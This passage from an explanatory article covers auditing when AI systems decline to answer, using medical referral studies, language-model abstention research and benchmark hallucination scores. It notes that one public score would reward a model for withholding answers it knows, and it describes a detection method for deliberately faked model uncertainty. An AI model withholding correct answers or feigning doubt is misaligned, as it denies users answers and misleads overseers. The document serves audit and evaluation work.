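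The hospital would need to audit about 370 scans to reduce the margin to 5 points. It could do this in nearly four years by auditing 5% of declined scans each year, or it could audit 18% of one year's declined scans. It would need to audit a larger share of the scans from small groups. If 100 of the declined scans are from children, a 5% audit will include about five of them. Even if the system got all five wrong, the hospital could say with 95% confidence only that rejection precision for children is at least 55%.

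Several details affect whether the result can be trusted:

- The choice has to be random. If doctors pick the scans that seem worth checking, the sample will probably contain too many unusual cases.
- The system's answer should go into a file and not to the doctor who is treating the patient. The specialists who establish the diagnosis shouldn't see it either, since wrong predictions made clinicians less accurate in Jabbour and colleagues' trial.
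- A language model that declines of its own accord may have no hidden answer. The auditor has to ask again and insist on one, and the model might have answered differently if it had never considered declining.

To find out whether the declined scans are also hard for people, the hospital could have two specialists read each audited scan independently, without seeing the later test results. If the specialists usually agree and are right, the abstentions mostly reflect the model's own limits. If they often disagree or are wrong, many of the scans are intrinsically difficult. For a system that answers questions, the auditor should also record whether each declined question had a correct answer.

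### What language models would have answered

Researchers can calculate rejection precision directly when they have an answer to every question. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) did this for 11 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, on 817 stored multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The models first answered every question after reasoning step by step. Under a different prompt, they listed the information needed for an answer, rated their confidence in each piece, and declined if the average was below 90%.

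Wrong answers fell from 13.1% of all questions to 8.9%, and the average model declined about 100 questions. But only 31.3% of the declined questions were ones the same model had got wrong when it had to answer.

The abstentions were still informative, because random abstention would have given a rejection precision of about 13%. Declining the same share of questions at random would have reduced wrong answers by only about 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 4.2 that Şenol observed. Two variants of the prompt gave rejection precisions of 36.0% and 34.4%. (The new prompt may also have changed some answers, as the option to abstain did for GPT-4o.)

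Şenol also tested five of the models on 300 ordinary factual questions. When the models reasoned step by step and had to answer, they got 41% wrong. With the new prompt, they declined 17% of the questions, and wrong answers fell to 27% of all questions. If the remaining answers hadn't changed, rejection precision would have been about 81%. So the same prompt and threshold can produce mostly needless abstentions on one set of questions and mostly justified ones on another, largely because the models make more errors on the second set.

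### Referral tests on stored medical data

In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) tested a system that labels cervical cells as normal or abnormal and refers doubtful ones to a specialist. They used 917 stored images of single cells. The system averaged the outputs of two networks and made 25 errors when it had to classify every image. The 72.8% of its answers with the highest confidence contained no errors.

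At that coverage, the system would refer about 249 images to a specialist, including all 25 it got wrong. Rejection precision is therefore 10%, meaning the system would have been right about nine in ten of the cells it referred. Precision couldn't have been higher at this rate of referral, because there were only 25 errors. The better of the two networks made its first error at 18.3% coverage, so avoiding all errors would have meant referring about 750 images.

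The 72.8% also depends on hindsight, because Albzour and Lam used the correct labels to find where the first error appeared. They warn that this point is not a clinically validated threshold. If they had fixed the threshold beforehand, 668 answers without an error would support an upper bound of about 0.4% on the error rate.

Almost three quarters of the cells were abnormal, whereas most slides in a screening programme are normal. The averaged system made fewer errors overall than the better single network (25 against 31), but it missed more abnormal cells when it had to classify every image (14 against 10).

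*COVER* (Song, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied a program that labels sleep stages in overnight brain recordings. The stored recordings came from 20 people and contained 42,308 segments of 30 seconds each. When the program had to label every segment, it got 24% wrong. The researchers trained a separate score to predict these errors and aimed for an error rate of at most 5% among the answered segments. Averaged over people, the system answered 50.4% of segments, with an error rate of 4.5%.

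They also published counts for each sleep stage, so readers can work out what the declined segments were like. N1 is the light sleep between waking and deeper sleep, N2 and N3 are progressively deeper, and REM is the stage with rapid eye movements, when most vivid dreams occur.

| True stage | Declined | Error rate among answers | Rejection precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | 42% | 1% | 44% |
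| N1 | 90% | 93% | 68% |
| N2 | 39% | 3% | 59% |
| N3 | 35% | 3% | 14% |
| REM | 77% | 15% | 27% |
| All | 49% | 5% | 44% |

The declined segments were of very different kinds. The system declined most of N1, which the program usually mislabelled. Human scorers find N1 particularly difficult as well, so many of these abstentions probably do reflect intrinsic difficulty. It also declined most of REM, but the program had labelled 73% of those segments correctly. And within N1, the few segments that the system answered were wrong more often than those it declined. (These groups depend on the correct answer, which nobody knows when the system decides.)

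The answered half of the recordings is therefore a poor sample of the whole. REM makes up 18% of all segments but only 8% of the answered ones. A doctor who used only the answered segments would probably greatly underestimate a patient's REM sleep.

Song and colleagues' learned score kept errors out of the answers much better than the largest class value did. With 20,639 segments answered in both cases, an early version of the score let through 867 errors, while the largest class value let through 1,467. Yet rejection precision rose only from 40% to 43%, because so many of the program's errors were already among the declined segments. When a system declines half its inputs, a large improvement in its answers may hardly change the share of declined inputs that it would have got wrong.

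The next table compares the main tests. The last column gives the rejection precision that a perfect ranking would achieve with the same number of declined inputs.

| Test | Declined | Error rate when answering everything | Rejection precision | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, misconceptions | 12% | 13% | 31% | about 97% |
| Pap smears | 27% | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Sleep stages | 49% | 24% | 44% | 49% |

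In each test, the model would have been wrong roughly two to four times as often as usual on the inputs it declined, but it would still have got most of them right.

The rule for combining several answers also affects what a referral means. Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Pathology Chest X-Ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms*, studied a model that looks for four conditions in stored X-rays. Its wrong predictions tended to be more uncertain than its correct ones. But one of their methods refers an X-ray only if the model is uncertain about all four conditions. If the model is confident that a patient has no fluid in the lung tissue, this method would not refer the X-ray, even if the model is uncertain about an enlarged heart.

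All of these tests used stored data rather than records of live use. The researchers could calculate rejection precision only because they had every hidden answer and label, which a working hospital doesn't have. No specialist received the referred cases, so the tests can't show how well one would have handled them. Song and colleagues state that they did not evaluate clinical use.

### What public scores count

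Public benchmarks also report how often released models decline. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), who work at the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even leading models scored only slightly above zero, on a scale from −100 to 100, at the launch in November 2025. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy.

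The results page for the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives three measures:

- *Accuracy* is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The *net score* rises with correct answers and falls with wrong ones, while an abstention has no effect. A score of zero means equal numbers of right and wrong answers.
- The *hallucination rate* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that aren't correct: wrong answers, partial answers and questions not attempted.

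Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answered about 12% of questions wrongly and declined or partly answered the other 9%. Its hallucination rate would then be 12 out of 21, or about 57%. Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rates, both 4%. A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, because very small models can have one too. LFM3-1.7B is next at 8%, and an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis page listed MiniCPM5-1B at 1%.

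To see how these measures treat abstention, take a model that would get 40 of 100 questions right if it had to answer them all:

| What the model declines | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate | Rejection precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 60 | −20 | 100% | – |
| 30 questions it would get wrong | 40 | 30 | +10 | 50% | 100% |
| Those 30, and 20 it would get right | 20 | 30 | −10 | 37.5% | 60% |
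| Everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 60% |

When a model answers a question wrongly instead of declining it, its hallucination rate and net score worsen, but its accuracy is lower only in comparison with a right answer. A needless abstention lowers accuracy and the net score because the model misses a point, but it improves the hallucination rate because the declined question is added to the denominator. Between the second and third rows, the model withholds 20 correct answers and its hallucination rate falls from 50% to 37.5%.

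None of the measures shows whether a model declined a question it could have answered or one it couldn't. A model that knew only 20 of the answers, got 30 questions wrong and declined the other 50 would have the same scores as the model in the third row, but its rejection precision would be 100% rather than 60%. To tell the two models apart, the company would have to make both answer the questions they had declined, as Pan and colleagues did in their study of refusals.

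These measures also feed into the company's overall index for ranking models. According to Raschka, version 5.0 of the index gives accuracy on this benchmark a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate a weight of 5%. If Fable 5.2 correctly answered another 1% of questions instead of abstaining, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy. But the share of questions it doesn't answer correctly would fall from 21% to 20%. With wrong answers still at 12% of all questions, its hallucination rate would rise from about 57% to 60%, and it would lose 0.14 points. At these rounded figures, the model would score slightly higher by withholding answers it knows.

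Training on the test questions would undermine the results and break the missing-at-random condition. There is little sign that the models did this, since net scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

### Checking whether the uncertainty is genuine

An auditor may also need to check whether a company is honest about its model's abstentions. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect the practice mentioned earlier, in which a company deliberately lowers a model's confidence so that it reports low confidence for chosen people while its predictions for them stay accurate.

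An outside auditor measures the model's calibration on a *reference set*, a collection of labelled cases that includes the people concerned. The auditor sorts the cases into bands by stated confidence and compares each band's average confidence with its accuracy. If the doubt is artificial, accuracy in some band will be much higher than the average confidence. A cryptographic protocol lets the company prove that the scores come from its actual model without revealing how the model works.

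The auditor needs to look at each band separately. In a test on census data, artificial uncertainty raised the overall calibration error only from 1.1% to 2.3%, but the error in the affected band was 9.2%. The cryptographic proof took less than a second per case for models of this size, but about five and a half minutes for a network that estimates age from photographs. At that rate, 1,000 cases would take almost four days.

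The check works only if the reference set contains enough people from the affected group. Suppose a lender's model assigns 55% confidence to its predictions for members of one group, but 95% of those predictions are correct. If the 50–60% confidence band of the reference set contains 50 people from this group and 50 others, for whom 55% is accurate, accuracy in the band will be 75%, and the 20-point gap is easy to see. With only five people from the group and 50 others, accuracy would be about 59%, and a 4-point gap could easily be chance.

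Rabanser and colleagues confirmed this by removing members of the affected group from the reference set, which made detection steadily less reliable. An auditor who uses cases supplied by the company has to trust that they are representative. Collecting the cases independently makes the check harder to manipulate but more expensive.

A failed check is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove intent. Models are often miscalibrated by accident. For example, both of Albzour and Lam's networks were underconfident about cervical cells until the researchers adjusted them. Some groups also get more abstentions without anyone planning it, as the experiments on classifiers showed.

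The check can also miss unfair treatment that doesn't involve the confidence scores. A lender could leave the scores well calibrated but require higher confidence for one group than for another. An audit of declined applicants by group could reveal this, because the hidden answers for the group with the higher threshold would be right unusually often. But an honest designer can produce the same pattern, for example by setting a higher threshold for newborns because a wrong answer would do them more harm.
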